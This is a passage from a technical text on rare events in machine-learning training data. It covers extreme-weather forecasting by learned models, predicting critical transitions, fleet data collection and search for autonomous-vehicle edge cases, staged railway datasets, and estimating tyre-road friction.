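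This is weaker evidence than the cyclone experiment. Capping the rainfall keeps the weather patterns that produce heavy rain in the training data but pairs them with a false value of 30 mm. Further training on those false values could lower the Dubai forecast regardless of what the original model had relied on. Sun and colleagues accept that a clear demonstration would require training GraphCast from scratch without the heavy storms, which would take a great deal of computing.

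They also found that comparable records in the training data do not guarantee an accurate forecast. The five heaviest storms of this kind in the test years each brought at least 90 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast predicted maxima of only 30 to 60 mm, even though its training data contained a similar storm with 126 mm. They attribute part of this shortfall to neural networks learning broad patterns more readily than small, sharp ones.

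Researchers disagree about how learned models perform on record-breaking weather in general. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected about 249,000 local heat, cold and wind records from 2020. Most of the learned models had smaller average errors on temperature than the leading European physics-based model, but the physics-based model did better on the records at nearly all forecast lengths. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the old record.

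Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) object in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that those learned models are trained to minimise squared error and give only a single forecast. Such a forecast estimates the average outcome, so it underestimates extremes for the same reason that the 27 m stopping distance in the earlier example is too short for a hidden oil spill. They tested newer learned models that produce a set of possible outcomes. Between 39% and 45% of the heat records in 2022 were hotter than every outcome in the physics-based set, compared with 9% to 17% for the learned model WeatherNext2. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based figure to between 9% and 16%, but the learned models still had better overall scores on extremes.

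Neither comparison contradicts the cyclone experiment, because neither team withheld severe events everywhere. Both teams defined a record separately for each place and month, and a temperature that breaks the March record in one region may be ordinary in another. A model can therefore do well on such records by translocation, applying what it learned in one region to another.

Tropical cyclones remain difficult to forecast even when the training data includes strong ones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that a learned model called FGN predicted storm locations better than the European physics-based set of forecasts for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but underestimated the strongest winds. The data may be part of the cause, because ERA5 understates peak winds in cyclones, and the models' wind speeds stayed close to ERA5 even after further training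 on better data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model trained on global weather data and a database of historical cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its predictions of path, intensity and size were on average as accurate as those that leading operational models made at least a day later. Accurate records of past cyclones probably contributed to this, though the model may also differ from earlier ones in other ways.

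StormGen, a model that generates the course of a rainstorm from its first hours, appears to be an exception. Tsao and colleagues trained it without the 96 storm records that had the most extreme combinations of duration and intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. For a typical excluded storm, 34.4% of the generated versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak intensity. However, the team set StormGen to generate an extreme storm, whereas FourCastNet had to predict from the weather alone that a storm would become extreme. They also excluded storms by the combination of duration and intensity, so the training data could still have contained long storms and intense storms separately. Tsao and colleagues want users to count the generated storms as scenarios, not as extra years of record, because StormGen does not establish how often such storms occur.

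### Making the parameter an input

Some systems change abruptly when a parameter passes a critical value. As the load on a power grid grows, for instance, the voltage can fluctuate within limits and then collapse. Researchers call this a critical transition and have tried to predict it with models that receive the parameter as an input.

*Machine learning prediction of critical transition and system collapse* (2020), from Ying-Cheng Lai's group at Arizona State University, is an early example. It uses a *reservoir computer*, a neural network whose internal state r is a long list of numbers. In simplified form, the network updates that state from the system's current condition x and the parameter p, and then predicts the next condition:

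r(t+1) = tanh(A r(t) + B x(t) + c p)

x(t+1) ≈ W r(t+1)

The weights in A, B and c are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only W, using recordings made at several values of p. To make a forecast, the researcher sets p to a value that was not recorded and feeds each prediction back in as the next x.

Zhai, Grebogi and Lai (2026), in *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?*, tested this on a simulated food chain of resources, consumers and predators. The parameter K is the amount of resources the environment can support. Below a critical value of about 0.99976, the three populations fluctuate indefinitely. Above it, they fluctuate for a while and then the predators die out. The reservoir computer, trained on simulations with K at 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, in which no population died out, correctly predicted the collapse at K = 1.0.

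The researchers gave the same task to Transformers, the type of network used in large language models. These had about a million trainable weights, compared with about a thousand in the reservoir computer, and received far more data. They predicted the fluctuations accurately at the three training values but wrongly predicted that they would continue at K = 1.0. The result was the same for a power grid, a laser system and a wave equation. Accuracy at the recorded values therefore did not show whether a model could extrapolate.

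These are short extrapolations. In the food chain, the training values are 0.01 apart and the test value is 0.01 beyond the last one. The test value in the power grid is also one training step beyond the last training value, and in the laser system it is slightly more than one step beyond.

The earlier braking example shows why it matters how far a forecast is from the recorded conditions. At 20 m/s, a car needs 25.5 m to stop when the friction coefficient μ is 0.8, 29.1 m at 0.7 and 34.0 m at 0.6. A quadratic curve through these three points gives 40.1 m at μ = 0.5, close to the true 40.8 m. On ice, at μ = 0.1, it gives 76 m, but the true distance is 204 m. Recording friction makes it possible to extrapolate, but the accuracy of the result depends on the form of the curve.

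Researchers have since extended the method and found some of its weak points. Köglmayr and Räth (2023), in *Extrapolating tipping points and simulating non-stationary dynamics of complex systems*, simulated behaviour beyond the transition while the parameter was still changing. Patel and Ott (2022), in *Using Machine Learning to Anticipate Tipping Points and Extrapolate to Post-Tipping Dynamics*, also obtained useful forecasts beyond the recorded range, but they warn that success may depend on very careful choice of the settings that engineers fix before training. A developer who has no recorded transition to compare against cannot directly confirm that choice.

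*RC Prediction* (2026) describes software with tests that distinguish a predicted collapse of the real system from a numerical failure of the model. The unstable FourCastNet forecasts that happened to reach 970 hPa show why such tests are necessary. Zhai and colleagues add that no method can predict exactly when a collapse will happen or what state will follow it. Differently trained reservoir computers predicted collapse at different times for the same parameter value, so a developer can expect at most a warning that a transition will occur within some period.

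All of this requires developers to have identified the parameter, measured it, and recorded the system for long enough at several values of it. The recordings must also change in some way as the transition approaches. For example, a car on a dry asphalt curve with a radius of 50 m starts to slide at about 20 m/s. If developers record only its path at 10, 12 and 14 m/s, the car follows the curve every time, and the recordings don't indicate the speed at which it will start to slide. If they also record how much the tyres slip, which increases as the tyres near their limit, a model has a trend to extrapolate from.

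### Which changes can be forecast

Developers have a reasonable chance of forecasting what happens when a familiar condition becomes more extreme, such as heavier rain, a closer cut-in by another car or slightly lower friction. The records must already contain the mechanism involved, and the new value must not be far beyond the recorded ones. The forecast is much more reliable if an engineer can supply the physical relation, as with braking distance.

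It can be hard to know in advance when a mechanism will stop applying. As water on a road gets deeper, tyres lose grip gradually until, above a certain combination of depth and speed, they ride up on the water and lose contact with the road. Extreme value theory could give a good estimate of how often rain leaves that much water, but records from shallower water would still be a poor guide to what the car does next. Someone has to know about aquaplaning to recognise this limit.

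A new traffic rule can't be predicted from earlier driving data. If a city decides to let cyclists ride through red lights after giving way, all the data recorded before then will reflect the old rule, which required them to stop. Extrapolating a trend or sampling the tail of a distribution won't reveal the change, because it comes from a decision by the city council. Earlier data also can't show how a new kind of road user will move. A person on an electric scooter has much the same outline as a pedestrian, but may travel at 6 m/s instead of 1.4 m/s. At that speed, a system that treats the rider as a pedestrian will misjudge their position by about 9 m after two seconds, and more recordings of pedestrians will not correct the error.

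People can often foresee such changes even though a model cannot compute them from past records. For example, councils publish proposed rules, and scooters reach some cities years before others. The cyclone experiment suggests that records from a place where the change has already happened can be worth collecting if road users there behave similarly. If the change has not happened anywhere, developers depend on experts to list it as a hazard, or on a system that detects it once it has begun.

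## Collecting rare cases from real operation

The simplest way to record a rare condition is to run vehicles until one encounters it. The timing is random, but the average wait depends only on how often the condition occurs and how far the fleet drives.

### How long a fleet waits

If a condition occurs at an average rate of λ per mile, and each occurrence is independent of the others, the chance of meeting it at least once in n miles is

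P = 1 − e^(−λn).

If a condition occurs once per million miles, the chance of recording it at least once is 63% after a million miles and 95% after 3 million. A fleet that drives 5 million miles a year records about 5 examples a year, though chance variation will put the count anywhere from 2 to 9 in most years. Collecting ten examples takes two years on average, but a developer who wants a 95% chance of having ten should allow just over three years. For a condition that occurs once per 100 million miles, the same fleet would need more than 300 years.

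*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) points out that the assumptions of a constant rate and independent events may fail when the vehicle's software or surroundings change. They also fail when events cluster. Suppose the average of 5 examples a year comes from an ice storm that strikes about once in ten years and produces 50 examples. The chance of getting no examples in a year is then about 90%, compared with 0.7% for independent events. The 50 examples also share one storm, one city and a few days of similar light, so they vary much less than 50 examples from 50 storms would.

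A developer can raise λ by choosing where to drive. One day of driving in a city with ice on 20% of days provides, on average, as much exposure to ice as 20 days in a city with ice on 1% of days. This helps only with conditions the developer has already listed, because nobody knows where to look for an unlisted one.

### Many kinds of rare event

Waiting becomes much less effective when the danger is spread over many kinds of event. If a car can meet 100 kinds of dangerous surprise, each once per million miles, it meets one surprise per 10,000 miles. The rate is the same if there are 10,000 kinds, each met once per 100 million miles. A developer therefore can't distinguish the two cases from the total count, although the number of repeats gives a clue.

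Suppose the developer successfully fixes each kind of surprise after the car first meets it. The table shows how many kinds remain unseen and how often the car still meets one of them.

| Miles driven | Unseen, of 100 kinds | Remaining surprises | Unseen, of 10,000 kinds | Remaining surprises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 37 | one per 27,000 miles | 9,900 | one per 10,100 miles |
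| 10 million | 0 | none | 9,048 | one per 11,000 miles |
| 200 million | 0 | none | 1,353 | one per 74,000 miles |
| 500 million | 0 | none | 67 | one per 1.5 million miles |

With 10,000 kinds of rare case, about 13.5% would still be unseen after 200 million miles, which would take the fleet in the earlier example 40 years to drive. The developer would also have only one record each of about 2,700 kinds, and probably no kind would have as many as ten.

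This is why Koopman objects to fixing edge cases one by one: the process might never make a vehicle acceptably safe. He made the argument in a 2018 paper on the heavy-tail safety ceiling, which he introduced in a post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018). In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compared 100 kinds of surprise, each once per 100 million miles, with 100,000 kinds, each once per 100 billion miles. In both cases a car meets one surprise per million miles. After a billion miles of testing, it has met each of the 100 kinds about ten times, but only 1% of the 100,000. Fixing that 1% lengthens the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. (Proving by driving that a vehicle is safe raises a separate problem of distance.)

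Nobody has shown that surprises in real driving are distributed like this. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on one slide, and *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) calls the distribution of driving conditions long-tailed but only "potentially" heavy-tailed. Real surprises would also differ in frequency. If kinds of surprise that occur once per million, 10 million, 100 million and a billion miles each cause a quarter of the events, every tenfold increase in mileage removes roughly another quarter of the original total.

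The argument also assumes that fixing one kind does nothing for any other. Suppose the 10,000 kinds fall into 1,000 families of ten, and the system can learn a whole family from one example. The car meets each family once per 10 million miles, so after 200 million miles it has almost certainly met them all, and the ceiling disappears. Whether collecting can succeed therefore depends heavily on how far a system generalises from one example. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* notes that some rare cases are not difficult even for a system that has never seen them, and Koopman expects developers to benefit somewhat from generalising recorded situations to classes of unusual ones. If systems generalise mainly between events with the same mechanism, as the cyclone experiment suggests, a collector might do better to look for one example of each mechanism than for every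 variation on it.

A developer cannot finish collecting rare cases if new kinds of event keep appearing. Suppose 100 new kinds appear each year, each occurring once per 100 million miles, and the fleet drives 100 million miles a year. The number of unseen kinds settles at about 100, because the fleet then meets 100 kinds for the first time each year, as many as appear. However long the developer keeps fixing them, the car will still meet an unfamiliar kind once per million miles. Doubling the fleet halves the number of unseen kinds and doubles the distance between first encounters, but there are still 100 first encounters a year. In his essay on the long tail, Koopman gives reasons to expect unfamiliar events to continue: the world keeps changing, and robotaxi companies are adding vehicles and cities.

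### Triggers on vehicles

Customers' cars drive far more miles than a test fleet, but their cameras produce too much video to send over a mobile network. A common solution is for the car to keep only the most recent video in memory, continually overwriting older video. A *trigger* is a rule that makes the car save and send the video in memory, for example when the driver brakes harder than a set limit. The developer then receives a few seconds of video from millions of miles of driving, and the rest is lost.

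NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), a report by the US road-safety regulator on Tesla's Autopilot driver assistance, describes how much data collection can miss when it depends on a trigger. Tesla largely received crash data only when an explosive charge had fired to deploy an airbag, tighten a seat belt or operate the bonnet's pedestrian protection. Airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes in the US. To send the data, the car also needed a mobile connection and an antenna that had survived the impact. NHTSA found crashes with Autopilot engaged that Tesla had not learned of through its data link.

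NHTSA was concerned with the crash rate, and Tesla may obtain training data in other ways. But a training set collected with the same trigger would contain few minor collisions, such as a car brushing a cyclist at low speed, and would overstate how violent crashes are. Similar selection can distort comparisons with other records. In a June letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) accused Tesla of counting its own crashes by airbag deployment and comparing the result with federal figures for crashes after which a vehicle was towed, a broader category.

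The saved recording should also be long enough to show the hazard coming into view. For 109 crashes in which a Tesla hit something ahead of it, NHTSA could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was at least 5 seconds in 59 of them, and over 10 seconds in 19 of those. A trigger that saved only the last 5 seconds before impact would miss the moment the hazard came into view in more than half of these crashes, so developers couldn't study what the system should have noticed earlier.

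A developer can also write a trigger for anything the car failed to predict, without having to name the event. The standard measure of surprise is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the car's prediction model gave to what happened. If the model gave a neighbouring car a 50% chance of staying in its lane and it stays, the surprise is 1 bit, while a swerve given a 1-in-1,000 chance has a surprise of about 10 bits. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) observes that such measures assume a short list of outcomes, such as passing or yielding, whereas a vehicle's position varies continuously. The paper proposes measures for continuous predictions and applies them to two events that Waymo cars had recorded. Both events were chosen because another vehicle had made a surprising manoeuvre, so the trial cannot show how often ordinary traffic would set off the trigger.

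A surprise trigger misses a pedestrian the car never detects, because the car makes no prediction that the pedestrian's behavior could contradict. A hard-braking trigger misses them too, because the car does not brake for them. To find such cases, the developer needs an independent signal, such as a driver taking over, or a random sample of recordings for people to review.

Random recordings also help preserve information about how often events occur. A folder of 500 hard-braking clips does not show whether the fleet drove one million miles or fifty million to collect them. If the developer logs the miles that the trigger monitored, it can at least calculate the rate of events that set off the trigger.

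### Searching stored recordings

A company with its own test fleet can store everything and search it later, so it can apply a new criterion to old drives. This is not possible when a trigger decides what to save, because the car has already overwritten the other data.

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that the robotaxi company Waymo built this way and released to researchers. It has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds, split into 2,037 for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. Each segment has video from eight cameras that together cover every direction. The paper gives the total length as about 12 hours, but 4,021 segments of 20 seconds come to about 22 hours.

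Waymo's software had already labelled the recordings with detected objects, their paths and the road layout. The team used these labels to write rules to find rare situations, such as uniformed people directing traffic, cyclists losing control, animals or metal debris in the road, and emergency vehicles blocking it. They also used Gemini, Google's multimodal language model, to search for particular unusual objects. They sorted the results into eleven categories, including one for situations that didn't fit any of the others.

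In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of recent driving, the automated search selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or 0.03% of the total, which is roughly one mile in 3,100. This rate is much higher than once in a million miles because it combines all the situations that met the criteria. Any particular situation, such as an officer directing traffic in fog, would be far rarer.

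Search gets harder as the target becomes rarer. Suppose an event appears in one clip in a million, and a detector finds 99% of true events but wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary clips. In a million clips, it flags an average of about one true event and 1,000 ordinary clips. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each flagged clip needs more than eight hours to find one example. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.001% would leave about ten false clips for each true one, while raising the detection rate to 100% would barely help.

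A 0.1% false-alarm rate seems realistic, based on Waymo's numbers. Reviewers rejected about 4,800 of the selected miles, which is 0.075% of the ordinary driving in the trial. Three in ten selected miles were still good because the situations Waymo searched for occurred in about 320 of every million miles. With the same false-alarm rate, a search for one mile in a million would return about 750 wrong miles for each right one.

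Adding a second detector can help. If it also has a 99% detection rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, and its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, only about one of the 1,000 false clips gets through. Independence is hard to achieve when both detectors work from the same images, because a plastic bag that looks like a small animal may trigger false alarms in both.

The 30% that reviewers kept measures how much of the selection was right, not how many rare situations remained in the other 6.38 million miles. If one in 10,000 of those miles contained a situation the search missed, it would have missed about 640 such miles, compared with about 2,070 that it found. A reviewer who watched 1,000 random miles would probably see none of them, and would need to watch about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing even one, so a developer can easily overestimate how complete a search has been.

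The cases that collection is most likely to miss are also the most valuable. Rules that rely on the software's own labels cannot find an animal that the software failed to detect. Searching with Gemini reduces this dependence because a different model analyzes the scene, but it finds only objects that someone thinks to search for.

Another approach ranks recordings by danger. Engineers often select clips in which the time to collision falls below a limit, but this calculation considers only two vehicles at a time and assumes simple motion. *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that it therefore misses hazards involving several road users or a blocked view. More detailed risk models take too much computing to run on every frame of a large archive. Xiong and colleagues used one to calculate risk scores for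 training recordings, then trained a faster network to predict those scores.

On a test dataset called FLUID, the network reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.792, which means it scores a randomly chosen hazardous segment above a randomly chosen ordinary one about 79% of the time. This is useful for deciding what to review first, but far from accurate enough for one-in-a-million events. The network's average precision was 0.825, but this figure depends on how common hazardous segments are in the test data and would be much lower in an archive where they make up 0.03%.

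A recording of a rare situation shows only one possible response, and perhaps a poor one. Waymo's raters therefore selected three possible paths for the car at the critical moment and scored each from 0 to 10, deducting points for dangerous or illegal driving, late reactions, needless braking and delay. In one comparison, further training a simplified driving model on the rare segments raised its average score from 7.14 to 7.22. The test situations resembled those in the dataset, so even this small gain may not extend to rare situations that the search criteria left out.

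### Roadside and dashboard cameras

Fixed roadside cameras record crashes even when none of the vehicles involved has sensors. Zimmer, Greer and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Critical Learning for Long-Tail Events*, built the TUM Traffic Accident dataset with four roadside cameras and laser scanners (LiDARs) on the A9 motorway at Munich. It contains ten real high-speed crashes, by day and night, including some in which cars overturned or caught fire. The team labelled 48,144 frames, with 294,924 boxes drawn on the images and 93,012 boxes in three dimensions.

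The frames from each crash, about 4,800 of them, provide far fewer independent examples than their number suggests, because consecutive frames are a tenth of a second apart and almost identical. If a developer divides the frames at random between training and testing, the system will be tested on near copies of its training data. Dividing them by crash avoids this, but holding back two of the ten crashes for testing leaves only eight for training.

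The team also searched 128 days of recordings, split into 12,290 videos of 15 minutes each. Their software first checks every vehicle's path against fixed limits. If this check indicates an accident, a trained network must also detect one in the images, with a score above 0.8 in at least three consecutive frames. Among 831,969 vehicles, the search found 3,748 standing in a driving lane, 138 standing on the shoulder and 120 breakdowns. Each video takes 234 seconds to process, so one graphics card would need about 33 days for the whole archive.

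Zimmer and colleagues acknowledge that the rules can recognise only rear-end collisions. The network runs only after the rules have flagged something, so it cannot detect other types of crash. The cameras also cover one stretch of motorway from the roadside, so their recordings are better suited to studying how vehicles move in a crash than to training a detector that uses a windscreen camera in a city.

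Dashboard cameras offer the driver's viewpoint in many more places. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed three-dimensional scenes from 4,244 of 4,375 public videos of driving through US roadworks, covering 35.2 hours in 17 cities. A single camera does not reveal absolute distances, since a small object nearby can look the same as a large one further away, so the team matched each video to Google Street View images with known positions to get the scale. In a check against a dataset with accurate positions, the typical error in the car's recovered path was under 10 cm, although the whole scene could be 3 to 9 m out of place on the map.

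Checking thousands of reconstructions by hand would have taken too long, so Ghosh and colleagues replayed each driver's path in a simulator that scores safe driving. Because the drivers had all completed their routes without incident, a low score probably meant an error in the reconstruction or the map. The researchers kept the 2,201 scenes that scored above 90 for testing driving software.

This check may discard some of the most unusual scenes. Ghosh and colleagues report that accurately recorded human driving in a set of difficult situations scored only 85 in the same simulator. A driver who must cross a double yellow line to get past roadworks can lose points even though the driving and the reconstruction are correct. A developer looking for rare cases should therefore examine a sample of the rejected scenes before deleting them.

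### Accident and near-miss records

Police reports and crash recordings contain events that a single fleet might never encounter, but they leave out the cases where a driver handled the same condition well. Suppose 1,000 drivers encounter an object in the road. Of the 900 who brake, 9 crash, and of the 100 who swerve, 5 crash. Most of the recorded crashes then involve braking, even though braking led to a crash 1% of the time and swerving 5%. Crash records alone are not enough to calculate these rates, and a system that learned from them to avoid whatever usually came before a crash would learn to avoid braking.

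The roadworks videos have the opposite bias, because all the drivers got through. They show a workable path past the cones, but not how close a driver can come to a worker before an accident. Combining them with accident records would help only if both covered similar roadworks. A fixed camera on a bend that often ices over has less of this problem, because it records cars that slide off, cars that nearly do and cars that slow down in time.

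Accident records are often incomplete as well. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes initially alleged to involve Autopilot use and set aside 131 as indeterminate. For the 510 most recent, it relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and data logs for only some. Even in its more detailed review of earlier crashes, it could measure how long the hazard had been visible in only 109 of 143 frontal collisions.

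These gaps matter for training because written accounts seldom give parameter values. "The car lost control on a wet road" does not give the water depth or the friction coefficient. The same NHTSA review counted 145 crashes in which a car lost its grip or spun, typically on a slippery surface such as a wet road. That count is enough to put low friction high on a list of hazards, but training a system on such crashes requires recordings of speed, steering and wheel slip.

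Near-miss records include drivers who recovered, but which ones depends on how a near miss is defined. If the criterion is hard braking, the records leave out drivers who saw the danger early and slowed gently, which is the behaviour a developer would most want a car to learn. A criterion based on distance would include a car that passed within half a metre of a pedestrian it never detected, if a roadside camera or another vehicle measured the gap. But it would also flag ordinary situations, such as people walking close to slow traffic on a crowded pavement.

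### Staged sessions

If a developer knows which case is missing, staging it may be quicker than waiting for it to occur. With actors and props on a closed track, the developer can record in an afternoon what a fleet might not record in years, and can choose the distance, speed and lighting. Koopman describes closed courses as safer than public roads, but expensive, hard to expand and limited to situations that somebody has thought of. Even the right recordings may not be enough. His essay cites a Wired report that a school district tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's cars to stop for its buses.

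Collecting railway data depends more on staging than collecting road data does, because people and obstacles seldom appear in front of a train and researchers have much more trouble getting access to tracks than to streets. *SynRailObs* (2025) reports no known dataset made specifically for detecting obstacles on railways. OSDaR23, a public dataset from 2023, has 1,534 recorded moments in 45 sequences. *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (2026) describes a collection of that size as including staged dangerous situations.

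Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues (2025) describe such a session in full in *RailGoerl24*. On 24 April 2024, they put a camera on a locomotive at a test centre in Görlitz, Germany, and filmed amateur actors on and near the track. The dataset has 61 sequences, with 12,205 labelled frames and 33,556 boxes around people. They extracted one frame in every 15 from video at 25 frames a second, so the footage lasts about two hours.

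Tagiew and colleagues planned the variety of people and scenes in advance. The actors ranged from children to elderly people, and the scenes included pregnancy, difficulty walking, groups of different sizes, and people with and without warning jackets. One person wore a kangaroo costume and another lay on the track. European safety assessments for driverless trains consider accidents but exclude suicides, so requirements drawn only from those assessments might omit a person lying on the rails. The researchers included one because a detector cannot determine why somebody is there.

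They also left the actors' faces unblurred, with the actors' agreement. If every person in the training data had a blurred face, a network could learn to detect the blur and then fail on people without it.

To protect the actors, the locomotive always moved away from them. This unavoidably biased the videos, because people in them become smaller over time, whereas people ahead of an approaching train become larger. Single frames are still usable, but Tagiew and colleagues warn that the videos are unsuitable for systems that analyse sequences from a train moving forward. Playing the videos backwards would make the train appear to approach, but the actors would also appear to walk backwards.

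The recordings all come from one day at one site, and none were made at night. The team could add darkness and different weather by recording another session, but they could not safely put a person in front of an approaching train. If they used a dummy instead, they would have to show that a detector trained on dummies also recognises people.

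## Detecting changes in parameters that are not measured

A car can cross a slippery stretch of road and store every camera frame and sensor reading without recording that the road was slippery. If the driver doesn't brake, accelerate or turn there, the tyres don't need the missing grip, and the car moves as it would on dry asphalt. More drives like this add miles on slippery roads but no examples of how low friction affects the car's motion.

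### What gentle braking reveals

If a car brakes at 2 m/s² on a level road, the friction coefficient μ must be at least 2/9.81, or about 0.2, because the tyres cannot slow the car at more than μg. That rules out ice with μ = 0.1, on which the car could brake at only about 1 m/s². It does not distinguish dry asphalt (μ = 0.8) from wet asphalt (μ of perhaps 0.5), because the car can brake at 2 m/s² on either. Only braking harder than 4.9 m/s² would show that μ is above 0.5.

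If a developer labelled each recording with the most friction the tyres used, the labels would mainly describe how hard people braked. For a gentle stop that used 0.2, an accurate label for the available friction is "at least 0.2", and the training method would have to accept such bounds as well as exact values.

Tyres do give a faint earlier sign. A braking wheel turns slightly slower than the car moves. The *slip ratio* is that difference divided by the car's speed. *High-Slip-Ratio Control for Peak Tire–Road Friction Estimation Using Automated Vehicles* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the friction force rises steeply with slip, peaks and then declines to a lower level. The height of the peak is the μ that limits braking, but most driving stays below a slip ratio of 0.05, short of the peak.

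Some estimators therefore use the steepness of the initial rise to predict the peak. Ojala (2026), in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*, warns that estimates of the steepness are noisy and that steepness may not correspond to friction on different surfaces. The speed differences are also small. At 20 m/s, a slip ratio of 0.01 is a difference of 0.2 m/s, and a rise that is 10% steeper on another surface would change that by only about 0.02 m/s, a fifth of the typical error Ojala assumes for satellite speed readings.

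Road agencies often measure friction by towing a trailer with a locked test wheel. The locked wheel slides fully, so the trailer measures friction beyond the peak and may miss the peak itself. *Roadway Friction Screening and Measurement with Automated Vehicle Telematics and Control* (Li, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the equipment is so expensive that agencies typically survey a road once a year or less. Such a survey describes the pavement but can't show whether there was ice on the night of a particular recording.

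### Driving hard enough to learn

In system identification, engineers infer a system's parameters from its recorded inputs and outputs. This requires *excitation*, meaning that the inputs must vary enough for different parameter values to produce measurably different outputs.

Suppose a car's deceleration is bp + c, where p is the brake pressure, b is the effectiveness of the brakes and c is the combined effect of slope and air drag. If the driver always brakes with p = 1 and the car slows at 2 m/s², the values b = 2 and c = 0 fit the records, but so do b = 1.5 and c = 0.5. More stops at the same pressure would not show which pair is correct, but one stop with p = 2 would, because the deceleration would be 4 m/s² with the first pair and 3.5 m/s² with the second.

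Friction is harder to infer than brake effectiveness because it barely affects the car's motion until the tyres approach their limit. It can also change within a few metres. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026) distinguishes *finite excitation*, which requires only a limited number of informative periods, from *persistent excitation*, which has to recur in every period. Finite excitation may be enough to estimate a constant such as the car's wheelbase, but tracking friction needs persistent excitation.

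The same paper describes set-membership identification, which discards only the parameter values that are inconsistent with the data. For friction, a developer might start with a range of 0.1 to 1.0 and, after the stop at 2 m/s², narrow it to 0.2 to 1.0. The range is still wide, which shows that the stop provided little information about friction. A method that always outputs a single number can hide this. *Forward-looking persistent excitation in model predictive control* (2020) lists drifting estimates and bursts of oscillation among the results of too little excitation.

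The manoeuvres that reveal the most about grip also use the most grip, so learning can conflict with driving safely. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) shows that in some systems this conflict remains however long the controller takes to learn. In one example, a controller does not know whether a device is healthy or worn. Each command of size u uses up θu² of a worn device's heat margin d, but none of a healthy one's. After each command, the controller receives a reading with mean θu if the device is worn and zero if it is healthy, and noise of standard deviation σ.

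Statisticians measure the evidence in a reading by the logarithm of how much more probable it is under one hypothesis than under the other. Here one command gives θ²u²/(2σ²) units of evidence on average. A worn device's margin limits the sum of all u² to d/θ, so the controller can gather at most θd/(2σ²) units on average within that margin, however long it continues. With θ = 1, d = 4 and σ = 1, that is 2 units. To keep the chance of wrongly treating a worn device as healthy below one in a million, the controller needs about ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 units. It must therefore keep treating a healthy device as worn in most cases.

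Saligrama also gives a braking example without this conflict, in which maximal braking is both safe and informative, and the controller can repeat it. Friction tests in a bend do have the conflict, because they use the grip that keeps the car in its lane, but braking hard on an empty, straight road mainly delays the car.

Liang and colleagues want automated vehicles to perform such tests while empty. When planning hard braking and acceleration, their controller allows for the car in front braking as hard as it can and limits how sharply the car behind would have to brake. In field tests on dry concrete, repeated runs gave consistent friction estimates, but this doesn't show that the estimates were accurate, and dry concrete leaves far more room for error than ice. Li and colleagues extended the scheme in a simulated road network, where ordinary cars supply many imprecise measurements and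 a few automated vehicles drive to where a more precise one would help most.

*Safe Performance-aware Online Input Design* (Liu and Khosravi, 2026) proposes a more gradual approach. Its controller starts with a wide set of models that might be true and permits only inputs that are very probably safe across that set. Among those, it favours inputs that are informative and perform the task well. As the data narrow the set, the controller can act less cautiously. The numerical tests used linear systems, whose response is proportional to the input. A tyre is roughly linear only at low slip, so the safety guarantee would not apply directly near the peak.

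### How accurately vehicles estimate friction

Ojala compared friction estimators on a simulated drive over patches of known friction. The standard ones were Kalman filters, which update an estimate with each new sensor reading. Adaptive versions ignored a tyre's readings when its slip was too small to distinguish from noise. Ojala's method, FrictionMap, works offline on the complete recording. It keeps only the moments when slip exceeds 0.15, takes the five highest ratios of friction force to tyre load in each 20 m of road, and fits a smooth curve through them.

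| Estimator | Average error in μ | How often the true μ lay in the stated range (target 68%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard filters | 0.26 to 0.29 | 8% to 38% |
| Adaptive filters | 0.10 to 0.14 | 88% to 90% |
| FrictionMap (offline) | 0.05 | 75% |

The standard filters were inaccurate and overconfident. They kept adjusting the friction estimate in response to readings that contained almost no information about friction.

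Even an error of 0.05 in the friction coefficient μ can be serious when μ is low. At 20 m/s, mistaking μ = 0.8 for 0.85 shortens the predicted braking distance by 1.5 m, while mistaking 0.1 for 0.15 shortens it by 68 m. An average error over all surfaces hides this difference, so a developer should examine the error on slippery patches separately.

Ojala made the simulated car accelerate, brake and steer sharply so that the friction limit would be detectable, and expects worse results from ordinary driving. Offline estimation is still useful for building a dataset, because developers can use a later event to label an earlier image. If a car skids at some point on the road, they can attach the measured friction to the camera frames in which that point was still 30 m ahead.

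A simpler task is to tell slippery roads from grippy ones. *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals* (Hariharan, Basiri and Singh, 2026) describes models meant to do this while a car is cruising, using signals such as wheel speeds, wheel torques and acceleration. The labels came from an optical sensor. A model made of decision trees recognised 92% of the snow and ice periods and 98% of the dry and damp ones, while a neural network recognised 89% and 99%.

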